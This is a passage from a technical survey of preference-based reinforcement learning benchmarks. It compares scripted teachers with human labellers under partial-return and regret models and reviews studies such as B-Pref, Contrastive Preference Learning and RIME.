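Five of B-Pref's teachers belong in the top-left cell, and Myopic is just outside it. The two matched cells form the grid's diagonal.

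A test on the diagonal cannot detect that the learner's assumption about how people score segments is wrong. Suppose an experimenter trains an agent on Oracle's labels, using a learner that assumes partial return, and the agent does well. Oracle would give the same labels whether people judge segments by regret or by partial return, so the learner would fit the same reward model and the agent would earn the same score. The result is therefore no evidence about how people judge. More tasks, labels and training runs would make the result more precise without changing this.

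A researcher who believed that people's preferences reflect regret could test a regret-based learner on labels from a regret-based teacher and succeed there too. Knox and colleagues compared the regret and partial-return models in 2022 by training each on labels it had generated itself. They describe such comparisons as normative because the results indicate which kind of label would be more useful if people could be persuaded to give it. They had to collect human labels to find out which kind people actually give.

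Tests in which the teacher and the learner use different preference models measure the harm done by one particular wrong assumption, and that harm may be small. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues found that assuming labels are based on partial return when they are based on regret is "not particularly harmful", as long as the learner avoids a specific pitfall.

The grid could have many more rows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a score that depends on what the labeller thinks the agent can do. Regret assumes that the labeller imagines optimal behaviour after the clip ends, whereas this model assumes that they imagine the behaviour they expect from the agent. In the paper's human study, priming changed people's preferences, so two people with the same goal could label the same pair differently. Priming can't affect a teacher that looks up the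 true reward, because that teacher has no expectations about the agent.

A matched test can still expose some weaknesses of a preference model if the tasks allow it. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the preferences stay the same and the learner cannot infer the constant from the labels. B-Pref compares only segments of equal length, but it does not expose this weakness because its episodes also have a fixed length, so the constant does not change which policy is best.

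Adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best when an episode can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If every reward is raised by 2, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In grid worlds where episodes could end early, they found that learners assuming partial return performed catastrophically without a special correction, with both synthetic and human labels. The synthetic result, which doesn't depend on whether people judge by partial return, shows that labels based on partial return leave out information the agent needs.

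### The reward that labels also grades

Labelling and grading also overlap in the benchmark, because SimTeacher labels segments with the true reward and B-Pref uses the same reward to measure how well the trained agent performs. Normalising the return also depends on the true reward, because it divides the agent's result by that of an agent trained directly on that reward.

Scoring methods by their return is consistent when the teacher is scripted, because the teacher's labels come from the same reward that the benchmark measures. When the teacher is a person, it can rank the worse method first. Suppose that someone wants the Walker robot to use both legs, as the human teacher in the PEBBLE experiment did, and labels its clips accordingly. One method learns this preference well and produces a robot that walks on two legs, with a normalised return of 0.9. Another learns it less well and produces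 a robot that hops quickly on one leg, with a normalised return of 1. The benchmark ranks the second method higher, although the first produced the behaviour the person asked for.

Changing the segment score does not remove this overlap. A teacher that labels by regret still calculates regret from the true reward, and the experimenter still grades the agent on that reward. Giving each simulated user a separate reward function, as Kim and Choi did, does not remove the overlap either, because each user's function both produces the labels and measures that user's satisfaction. An experimenter could avoid the problem by asking the people who gave the labels to compare the finished agents, but that would bring back the cost and delay that scripted teachers were meant to avoid.

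### What a matched test is good for

Other fields have argued about the same practice for decades. In an inverse problem, a researcher works backwards from measurements to a hidden cause, such as the shape of an object that scattered a wave. Testing a method on synthetic data requires a model that turns causes into measurements, and it is tempting to reuse the model that the method assumes, a practice known as the "inverse crime." Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, traces the name to a standard reference on scattering. That reference warns that the practice can make the inversion trivial, and says synthetic data should come from a program with "no connection" to the method under test. Wirgin questions whether researchers should always avoid the inverse crime.

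There is a good case for starting with a matched test. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for imaging the inside of an object from electrical measurements, calls it a natural first test because failure can help diagnose faults in the program. It recommends an independent model only for later tests. The same reasoning applies to preference learning. Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that human labellers cannot be the cause of a failure with synthetic labels.

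Matched tests can also compare methods fairly. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) used the same process to generate its training and test data, and justified this as a way to compare only the loss functions, with everything else held equal. The paper argues that a different process might lower the quality of all the results but should not change which loss function did better. The researchers checked this by varying the amount of blur in the data, and the ranking of the loss functions stayed the same.

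B-Pref's main comparisons fit this defence well. PEBBLE and PrefPPO assume the same preference model, so a wrong segment score would probably hurt both, and PEBBLE's advantage comes from how it trains the agent. The experiments on choosing pairs also keep the preference model fixed, but the defence is somewhat weaker for them. A selection method that favours close calls depends on how the teacher answers them, and a person and a program are most likely to differ on those answers.

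The defence fails when the competing methods assume different segment scores. If one learner assumes partial return and another assumes regret, a teacher that uses partial return matches the first but not the second, and the first may win because of that match. Checking the result with several B-Pref teachers would not help much, since most of them change only the labelling rule. The blur test had a similar limit, because it varied only the strength of one kind of distortion.

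An experiment with Oracle can show that one method needs half as many labels as another, but not how many labels a person would have to give. A person might even need to give fewer than Oracle, since human labels worked better than the same number of synthetic ones on Christiano and colleagues' Ant task.

### Theory about wrong models of people

Several theoretical papers analyze how much worse a learned reward gets when the learner has the wrong model of a person. Most study inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner watches someone perform a task and infers the reward from their actions. The usual model there is Boltzmann rationality, meaning that the person is more likely to choose actions with higher long-term value, just as a Bradley–Terry teacher is more likely to choose segments with higher scores.

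In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that in any task with continuous actions, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model and still lead the learner to infer a badly wrong reward. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset, and they consider such a person unlikely in practice.

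The reassuring result assumes a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out such cases. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further must not make them choose vanilla more often. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the gap between the person's behaviour and the model, so a model closer to the person's behaviour guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

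The guarantee can be weak in practice. For a person who discounts the future too heavily, the limit on the behavioural gap is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where γ̃ is the discount factor that the learner assumes and γ* is the person's own. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this comes to 800, which is too large to promise much. The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. The same held when the researchers built a model of human play from the games of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early.

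In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They described the problem in the same terms as the grid, with one function, g, producing the data from the true reward and the learner assuming another function, f. They proved that a learner assuming Boltzmann rationality is certain to rank all policies correctly only if it makes no mistake other than a wrong β. At the time, they presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would have only a slight effect.

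Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), contradicts this. It measures the error in the learned reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the learned and true reward functions rank all policies identically. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the result off by about 0.5 for some reward functions, which makes it nearly unrelated to the true one. The same is true of small errors in the learner's model of how actions change the environment.

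Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measured error as the plain distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing its ranking of policies. If all the rewards are tiny, a function and its opposite are close together, although they rank policies in reverse. The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate proved that bad cases exist among all possible reward functions, and they accept that restricting the possible functions might remove some of them. The experiments of Hong and colleagues suggest that ordinary biases in simple tasks may not produce such cases.

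The theorems about discount factors do not apply directly to B-Pref, because a learner that assumes partial return can fit its labels without a discount factor or a model of the environment. They could matter more for a learner that assumes regret, since regret depends on how much reward the agent could still earn after the clip. The result about β has an exact counterpart for comparisons, as the example of rewards ten times too large showed.

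A model that predicts people's choices well may still have the wrong reward. In the gambling example, reward functions with prizes of 9 and 11 both agree with every label that Oracle gives, yet they make opposite actions optimal.

Chan and colleagues compared a learner that had the correct model of each simulated person's irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. B-Pref's learner also assumes the same model for every teacher, and Lee and colleagues cite work by Chan and colleagues when they warn that this could lead to poor inferences. But the simulated people differed in how they planned, while most of B-Pref's teachers differ only in how they turn a correct reward total into a label.

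Theory about comparisons themselves is scarcer. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that has to estimate the hidden part of the state. Errors in these estimates add a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the one due to limited labels. The analysis still assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it covers a learner that misperceives the clips but not a teacher who scores them differently.

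## Teachers that label by regret instead of summed reward

A scripted teacher does not have to compare sums of reward. It can instead prefer the segment in which the agent made better decisions, which is what regret measures. The calculation uses the value of a state, V\*, which is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that state until the task ends. If every action has a predictable result,

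regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)].

The bracket is the best total the agent can still reach after doing what it did in the segment. Regret is zero if every action was optimal, and positive otherwise. The regret preference model puts this score into the usual logistic rule:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic[regret(B) − regret(A)].

### A worked example

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The value of a state is then minus its distance from the goal. Segments A and B both start 5 steps from the goal and last 2 steps. In A, the agent walks towards the goal and ends 3 steps away. In B, it walks in the opposite direction and ends 7 steps away.

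| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

B has a regret of 4 because each wrong step wastes one move and requires another to undo it. Under the regret model, a teacher prefers A with probability logistic(4), about 0.98. The two segments have equal partial returns, so the usual Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.5, and an oracle teacher has no basis for choosing between them. Knox and colleagues illustrate regret with a similar pair and suspect that their readers will prefer the segment that moves toward the goal.

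This disagreement would disappear under a different reward function. Suppose the designer also gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and takes away 1 point for each step in the wrong direction. The partial returns become 0 for A and −4 for B, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 0.98 probability of being preferred, as it does with regret. The regrets are still 0 and 4, since the best policy now earns 0 from every state. The partial returns changed because the designer spread the same task's reward differently over the steps.

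Many benchmarks, including all four B-Pref tasks, have dense rewards of roughly this kind. If the reward tracks progress closely, a partial-return teacher and a regret teacher will agree on most pairs, so an experiment can't show much about which one people resemble.

Partial return and regret can still disagree when rewards are frequent. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. One clip ends just before the car crashes, so it contains no penalty. In the other, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall and loses points. Partial return favours the first clip, while regret favours the second. The two scores can also differ on Meta-world's robot-arm tasks. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted 5,000 samples from Bin Picking and found that most of the true reward arrived when the arm completed the task, whereas regret was spread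 more evenly over the steps. A teacher using partial return would therefore have little basis for choosing between clips from early in an attempt.

### When outcomes depend on luck

If an action can have several results, the formula above would blame the agent for bad luck. The general definition replaces the actual outcome with the expected one. For each step it takes

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a),

where Q\*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps.

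Labeling by regret solves the gambling problem from the previous section, in which an oracle teacher's labels could not show whether the agent should gamble. If the prize is 11, gambling has a regret of 0 and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. If the prize is 9, the regrets are reversed. A regret teacher therefore gives different labels in the two cases, even without noise. Knox and colleagues proved more generally that, with unlimited labels for every possible pair, regret labels always contain enough information to recover a reward function with the right optimal policies.

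Another test used small grids with risky cells that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. When the amounts were 1,000 and −50, learners trained on regret labels were near-optimal on all ten grids. Learners trained on partial-return labels were near-optimal on none, with or without noise in the labels.

The drawback is that a regret teacher has no preference between two clips in which the agent takes the same gamble, even if the agent wins in one and loses in the other. Some people would surely prefer the winning clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the labelling interface.

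### What people preferred in a delivery task

To compare the two models with real preferences, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants watched a delivery van move around a 10 × 10 grid. Each move subtracted 1 point on a white road and 2 on brick. A coin added 1 point and a roadblock subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the episode.

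The participants first learned these rules, stated in dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 for poor scores on a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a clip with a sheep collision to one without. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 labels.

The researchers then calculated how well each preference model predicted the labels, given the reward function the participants had learned. A lower cross-entropy loss means better predictions.

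| Preference model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 |

Regret fits better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual answers well. The regret model's loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of 0.56, and the summed-reward model's loss of 0.620 is equivalent to a probability of 0.54. Ties account for some of the loss, because the lowest possible loss on a tie is 0.693.

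Knox and colleagues also deliberately included many pairs of clips on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to compare, but the result is better evidence of which model is right when they disagree than of how often they would disagree on ordinary clips.

The last row of the table comes from a model with separate weights for a segment's starting value, partial return and final value. Regret fixes these weights at −1, 1 and 1, and partial return fixes them at 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The participants weighted the van's final position almost as heavily as the rewards in the clip, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret does. On this evidence, a regret teacher is closer to people than an oracle teacher is, but still differs from them systematically.

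Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, but this did not improve any model's fit. The result is evidence against B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which errs equally often on easy and hard pairs, but it is weak evidence because the researchers had already excluded anyone who made the most blatant error in the task.

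In the first round of data collection, the researchers gathered 1,437 labels and used them to train two reward functions, one under the regret model and one under the partial-return model. They scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random movement and 1 is optimal. The regret model's policy scored 0.999, and the partial-return model's policy scored −12.7.

Most of this gap comes from the constant described in the previous section, which partial-return labels do not determine, rather than from how people judge clips. Only pairs in which a segment ended before its third step could have determined the constant, and the first round contained none. Removing only the pairs with early endings from the full dataset produced the same two scores.

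With the full dataset, both learners did well. The researchers then divided the labels into smaller training sets and counted a score above 0.9 as near-optimal. Both learners always reached that level with about 180 labels or more. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret learner reached it more often. Once the labels determine the constant, the regret model's main benefit in this task is that it needs fewer labels.

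### Crossing the teachers and the learners

Knox and colleagues also ran tests with scripted labels on 100 randomly generated versions of the delivery task. They began with matched tests. The table gives the number of versions on which the resulting policy was near-optimal.

| Number of labels | Regret teacher and learner | Partial-return teacher and learner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
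| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Thirty regret labels were slightly more useful than a hundred partial-return labels.

They then trained each learner on the other model's labels to fill in the two mismatched cells of the teacher-by-learner grid. Each learner did best with labels from its own model. The four combinations ranked as follows.

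| Labels produced by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 2nd | 4th |
| Regret | 3rd | 1st |

The regret learner performed best with a regret teacher and worst with a partial-return teacher. An experimenter who tested both learners with the usual oracle teacher could therefore conclude that assuming regret is a mistake, even though the regret learner did better with human labels in the same kind of task. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a regret learner may be more sensitive to labels that depart from its assumption, but this does not worry them because people do not seem to judge by partial return.

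The regret model's advantage may be smaller on standard benchmarks, because these tests used three-step segments. Knox and colleagues repeated the matched tests on 30 grids with segments of up to 20 steps. With noiseless labels, longer segments made the partial-return model much better and left the regret model about the same. At 20 steps the two models performed similarly, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. B-Pref uses segments of 25 and 50 steps, but steps in a simulated robot's movement are much smaller than moves on a grid, so the lengths are not directly comparable.

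### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods that assume partial return work as well as they do. In 2023, Knox and colleagues offered an explanation based on what these methods learn from regret labels.

The learner looks for a number at each step such that the sums over two segments explain the label. It treats these numbers as rewards. But if the labels come from regret, the numbers that explain them are the negated regrets of the individual steps, known as optimal advantages:

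A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

An optimal action has an advantage of 0, and any other action has a negative advantage. On the grid with a reward of −1 per step, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. These advantages equal the rewards that the designer produced earlier by rewarding progress.

An agent that treats the advantages as rewards will still behave optimally. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so the agent earns a total of 0 if it always takes an optimal action and less if it ever takes another. Learning may even become easier, because the agent finds out immediately whether each action was good. Across 100 grids, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from an advantage function estimated from 100,000 regret labels than from the true reward.

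The mismatch becomes harmful when errors in the estimated advantages move the highest advantage in a state away from 0. Such errors are easy to make because the labels again do not determine the constant. Suppose every estimate on the grid is 1.5 too high. A move towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. An agent that steps back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, and if later rewards count as much as early ones, it does best by never finishing. If every estimate is instead 0.5 too low, each extra step lowers the total reward, so the agent goes straight to the goal.

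If the agent can gain reward by going round in a loop, it never stops, which is bad in a task it should finish. If every loop loses reward, the agent tries to end the episode, which is bad in a task where it should keep going. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state avoids both problems, because adding a constant does not change which action is highest.

Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the estimates in 1,080 training runs, and the results differed in only 75. The loop rule correctly predicted which way would do better in 73 of those. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

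They recommend including segments that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after it. This moves the highest value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

A learner that assumes partial return recovers something close to the reward if the labels come from partial return, and something close to the advantage if they come from regret. An agent can usually learn good behaviour from either, which largely explains the success of the partial-return assumption. Knox and colleagues extend the argument to language models. When developers fine-tune a model on comparisons between single responses and treat each response as a separate task, the partial-return and regret assumptions lead to the same algorithm.

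The evidence for this explanation is limited to small grid tasks with labels from a regret teacher. Human judgements in the delivery task lay between the two models, and a learner may not turn such a mixture into a useful reward. Knox and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the partial-return assumption, because it often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

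### Contrastive Preference Learning and its regret labels

A regret learner has to know the value of every state under a reward function that keeps changing as it learns. On a small grid this is manageable, but on a robot it is very expensive. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way round the problem. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In that setting the optimal policy π\* satisfies

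A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s),

where α sets how much variety is worth. The advantage of an action is thus a multiple of the log-probability that the optimal policy would choose it. Hejna and colleagues substitute this into the regret preference model. The score of a segment becomes the sum of α log π(a | s) over its steps, and the algorithm adjusts the policy π until these scores explain the labels. It needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

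The main experiments used six Meta-world tasks and required a scripted teacher that labels by regret. The labels were produced in four steps.

1. They trained a policy for each task until it succeeded about half the time, and recorded 2,500 episodes of its behaviour.
2. They cut segments of 64 steps from the recordings.
3. They trained a second agent with soft actor-critic (SAC) on the true reward, using the recordings as well as new experience, until it always succeeded. Its networks supplied estimates of V\*.
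4. They scored each segment as the discounted true reward within it, plus the discounted value of its final state, minus the value of its first state. This is the negated regret. The segment with the higher score won the comparison.

A regret teacher introduces a kind of label error that a partial-return teacher does not have, because it relies on a neural network's estimate of how well an expert could do from any state, while a partial-return teacher only adds up known rewards. Hejna and colleagues tried four ways of estimating regret that are equivalent in theory but disagreed in practice, and they chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. Agreement is a reasonable criterion, but it can't reveal an error that all four share. They also had to change the tasks to get good labels, for example by showing the agent where the goal was.

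The main baseline was Preference IQL, which learns a reward function by assuming that preferences depend on partial return, the summed reward of a segment, and then trains a policy on recorded data. It was trained on the same regret labels. Contrastive Preference Learning beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies used the simulator's state directly and each segment appeared in one comparison. When the policies used camera images instead, Contrastive Preference Learning and Preference IQL performed about equally on most tasks.

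The teacher in this experiment still shares an assumption with a learner, but the assumption is now regret instead of summed reward, so the labels fit the new method and not its competitor. Hejna and colleagues argue that this mismatch should, if anything, help the competitor, because it learns an informative, advantage-like reward from regret labels. In the crossed tests on grids, however, the partial-return learner did better with partial-return labels than with regret labels. The mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole difference in the robot experiments, because the gap mostly disappeared when the policies used images, even though the labels were the same. Labeling the same segments by partial return and running both methods again would test this directly.

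The paper's only other labels come from people who compared clips of simulated walking and hopping robots for an earlier study. With these labels, Contrastive Preference Learning scored higher than Preference IQL on three datasets and much lower on the fourth. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labeller's pre-planned rules for the fourth dataset did not match regret.

### Whose regret?

Cho and colleagues object that Contrastive Preference Learning does not take into account which policy produced a segment. It judges each action as though an optimal agent would take over afterwards. Their method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning, compares the optimal policy with the policy that was actually in control:

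regret = V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a),

where Q^π is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a and then carries on with its own policy, π.

The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose an agent 5 steps from the goal takes one step towards it, but its policy is poor enough that it will need ten more steps on average to finish. Ignoring the bonus for variety, Q^π is −1 − 10 = −11, and the regret is −5 − (−11) = 6. The optimal advantage of the same step is 0, because the step was correct.

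If a dataset mixes segments from good and bad policies, the same action may lead to success in one segment and failure in another. A learner that assumes every segment came from an optimal agent can attribute the difference only to chance, so it misjudges how the environment works. To prevent this, Cho and colleagues attach to each segment a record of the policy that produced it.

Under this definition, a scripted teacher can give two identical clips different scores if different agents produced them. A person who watches only the clips could not make that distinction, although someone who has watched an agent fail for an hour might well judge its next clip differently. Whether the definition describes human labellers depends on what they know and expect, so recordings from different policies cannot settle the question without human labels.

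*PAWS* (2026) labels segments by the probabilities that an expert policy gives to their actions. Under the equation that Hejna and colleagues use, the logarithm of such a probability is the advantage divided by α, so this is also a form of regret teacher if the expert is optimal. Contrastive Preference Learning fits the same quantity. With that learner, the overlap would be almost complete, because the teacher would score a segment by how probable its actions are under an expert, and the learner would search for the policy that reproduces those scores. The choice of calculation matters here too, since action probabilities were one of the four methods that gave Hejna and colleagues conflicting estimates.

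Regret teachers are more informative when the learner does not assume regret. If a method that assumes partial return still does well with regret labels, it can learn from labels that violate its assumption, which an oracle teacher cannot test. A regret-based method would need to do well with partial-return or human labels to show the same robustness, because regret labels match its assumption.

### Changing the labeller instead of the model

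The mismatch between people and a preference model can also be reduced by changing how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people compare clips more like the model that the learner assumes, without changing what those people wanted the agent to achieve. To keep those goals fixed, they taught all participants the reward function first. Most of the experiments used versions of the delivery task.

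In the first experiment, the screen showed either each segment's partial return or its regret beside the clip. Nobody told the participants to use the number, but each group's preferences moved significantly towards the model based on the number it saw. This is only a proof of concept, because to display the number, the experimenter must already know the reward function that is supposed to be learned from the labels.

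The second experiment trained participants to calculate partial return or regret. They practised with feedback, then labelled 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Both groups again moved significantly towards their model. The training carried over to a new task with a spaceship and a different reward function for the partial return group, but not for the regret group. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation had tired them out.

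Regret also left less room for improvement. In the spaceship task, people with no special training already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return model.

The third experiment changed only the question on the screen. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted people's preferences towards partial return by a significant but fairly small amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

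A follow-up added tunnels that carried the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers also tried to steer people towards a third score, the change in expected return, which counts the actual outcome of a gamble. Neither new question moved people significantly towards its intended model. The question written for the change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them significantly towards regret instead.

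| Intervention | Intended model | Participants (intervention / control) | Shift towards the model | Better reward learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | No |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes, p < 0.01 | Yes |
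| Training, new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Small, p < 0.05 | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significant | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

The last column compares how often each set of labels led to near-optimal behaviour, which the researchers judged from the plotted results without a significance test. Training people in partial return made their labels fit that model better, but the reward learned from those labels was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial-return labels leave out. An accurate match between labeller and learner is therefore not enough if the labels contain too little information about the task.

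In the training and question experiments, the significance tests compare individual labels, but each group's labels came from only nine or ten people. Labels from the same person tend to be similar, so it is probably less certain than the p-values suggest that another ten people would respond the same way.

Even so, the results suggest that an oracle teacher is a better stand-in for people who have learned to add up rewards than for people who just say which clip they prefer. The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study, who received detailed instructions, were probably closer to the first group. A study that reports human labels without the exact question and the training given to labelers omits details that can affect the labels.

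## Errors that depend on what the clips show

A regret teacher changes what counts as the better clip, while other researchers have kept summed reward as the standard and changed which pairs of clips the teacher mislabels. B-Pref's Mistake teacher reverses one label in ten regardless of what the clips show, but a person is more likely to misjudge two robots walking at nearly the same speed than to prefer a fallen robot to a walking one. A method can take advantage of random errors, and may then do well in tests for a reason that does not apply to people.

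### How RIME finds wrong labels

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, is a version of PEBBLE that checks each label against the reward model's current prediction. It relies on the common finding that neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. If a teacher reverses labels at random, most labels on any kind of pair of clips are still correct. The reward model learns the correct pattern first, and the reversed labels then disagree with its predictions.

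Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the teacher's choice. RIME measures how suspect a label is by −ln p, which is also its loss. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives every right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong one. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

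If ρ is 0.1, this comes to 2.35, far above the loss of any correct label. In practice, RIME takes ρ from the labels it used in the previous update and adds an allowance that shrinks during training. At each update it sorts all the labels again:

- If the loss is below the threshold, RIME trains on the label.
- If the loss is above 6.9, meaning that p is under 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses the label and trains on the reversed version.
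- If the loss is in between, RIME leaves the label out of this update.

With 30% of labels wrong, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. These values correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%, so by the end almost all the labels RIME trained on for Button Press agreed with its reward model.

Such a filter can make early mistakes persist. Cheng and colleagues therefore warm-start the reward model by training it to predict the exploration reward before the first labels arrive. On Walker with 30% wrong labels, RIME reached a return of 741 with the warm start and 457 without it, while PEBBLE reached 431.

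The main experiments used the Mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each. The table gives averages over all five rates.

| Task | Measure | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Return | 692 | 838 |
| Cheetah | Return | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped | Return | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press | Success rate | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | Success rate | 19% | 52% |
| Hammer | Success rate | 26% | 42% |

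RIME broke down when 40% of labels were wrong on Cheetah and 45% on Walker, and larger label budgets did not rescue it.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. They told the students only that a one-legged hopping robot should do backflips, and each student gave 100 labels per method. The students disagreed with a hand-written backflip reward on nearly 40% of pairs, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. On Cheetah, 10,000 labels had not been enough at a similar rate of random errors. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the students' disagreements were less harmful than random flips. The disagreements may have been mostly on close pairs, or the students may have had a different and equally learnable idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated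 errors that resemble human ones more closely.

### Mistakes on close pairs

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, built a teacher that errs only when the two full attempts from which the segments come are about equally good. If the attempts' total true rewards differ by less than a set fraction of the agent's recent average return, the teacher labels the pair at random. Otherwise it picks the segment with the higher partial return. Because the test compares full attempts, the label can be random even if the two segments look quite different.

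The fraction that Mu and colleagues call an "error rate" is not the proportion of wrong labels. In a running version of Walker with the fraction set to 0.3, the teacher could tell apart only 24% of the pairs chosen by disagreement between reward models. It guessed on the other 76%, so about 38% of its labels would have been wrong. With the selection method that Mu and colleagues propose, the teacher could tell 46% of pairs apart, which implies about 27% wrong labels. A better selection method thus gets more accurate labels from this teacher, but not from the Mistake teacher, whose error rate is the same on every pair.

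Selecting pairs by disagreement between reward models leads to pairs with close returns. If several models estimate each segment's return with the same amount of random error, their predicted preferences differ most when the two returns are equal, because the logistic curve is steepest there. Mu and colleagues derive this result under an approximation. The pairs rated most informative for the learner are therefore often the hardest for a person to judge.

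The authors also tested the idea on themselves by labelling 60 pairs of clips at each of several differences in return. Their agreement with the true reward fell as the difference shrank. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports a similar test in which the labellers, again the authors, could skip unclear pairs. They answered more often and more accurately as the difference grew.

A second test in *CLARIFY* compared two methods of choosing pairs of clips for the same walking robot task. The same group of labellers made errors, judged by the true reward, on 13% of the pairs they answered when *CLARIFY*'s method chose the pairs, and on 33% when a method based on disagreement chose them. A single figure for human error, such as Mistake's 10%, therefore means little unless we know how the pairs were chosen.

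These tests provide less evidence about what people want, because the labellers, like Christiano and colleagues' contractors, were following instructions. *CLARIFY* instructed its labellers to judge the robot's stability first, then its movement, then its posture, and named the corresponding term of the reward function beside each step.

### Eight kinds of structured error

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) gave errors of this kind a general form. Let O(A, B) be 1 if segment A has the higher true return and 0 otherwise, and let N(A, B) be the probability that the teacher reverses the label. Then

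P(teacher picks A) = O(A, B) × [1 − N(A, B)] + O(B, A) × N(A, B).

If N is constant, this is the Mistake teacher, whose errors Li and colleagues call uniform noise. They compared uniform noise with eight kinds in which N depends on the pair of clips.

| Noise | Pairs that get wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Distance | The states and actions in the two clips are nearly the same |
| VAE | A neural network compresses the two clips into nearly the same code |
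| Magnitude | One clip has much larger motor torques, or on the arm tasks more hand movement |
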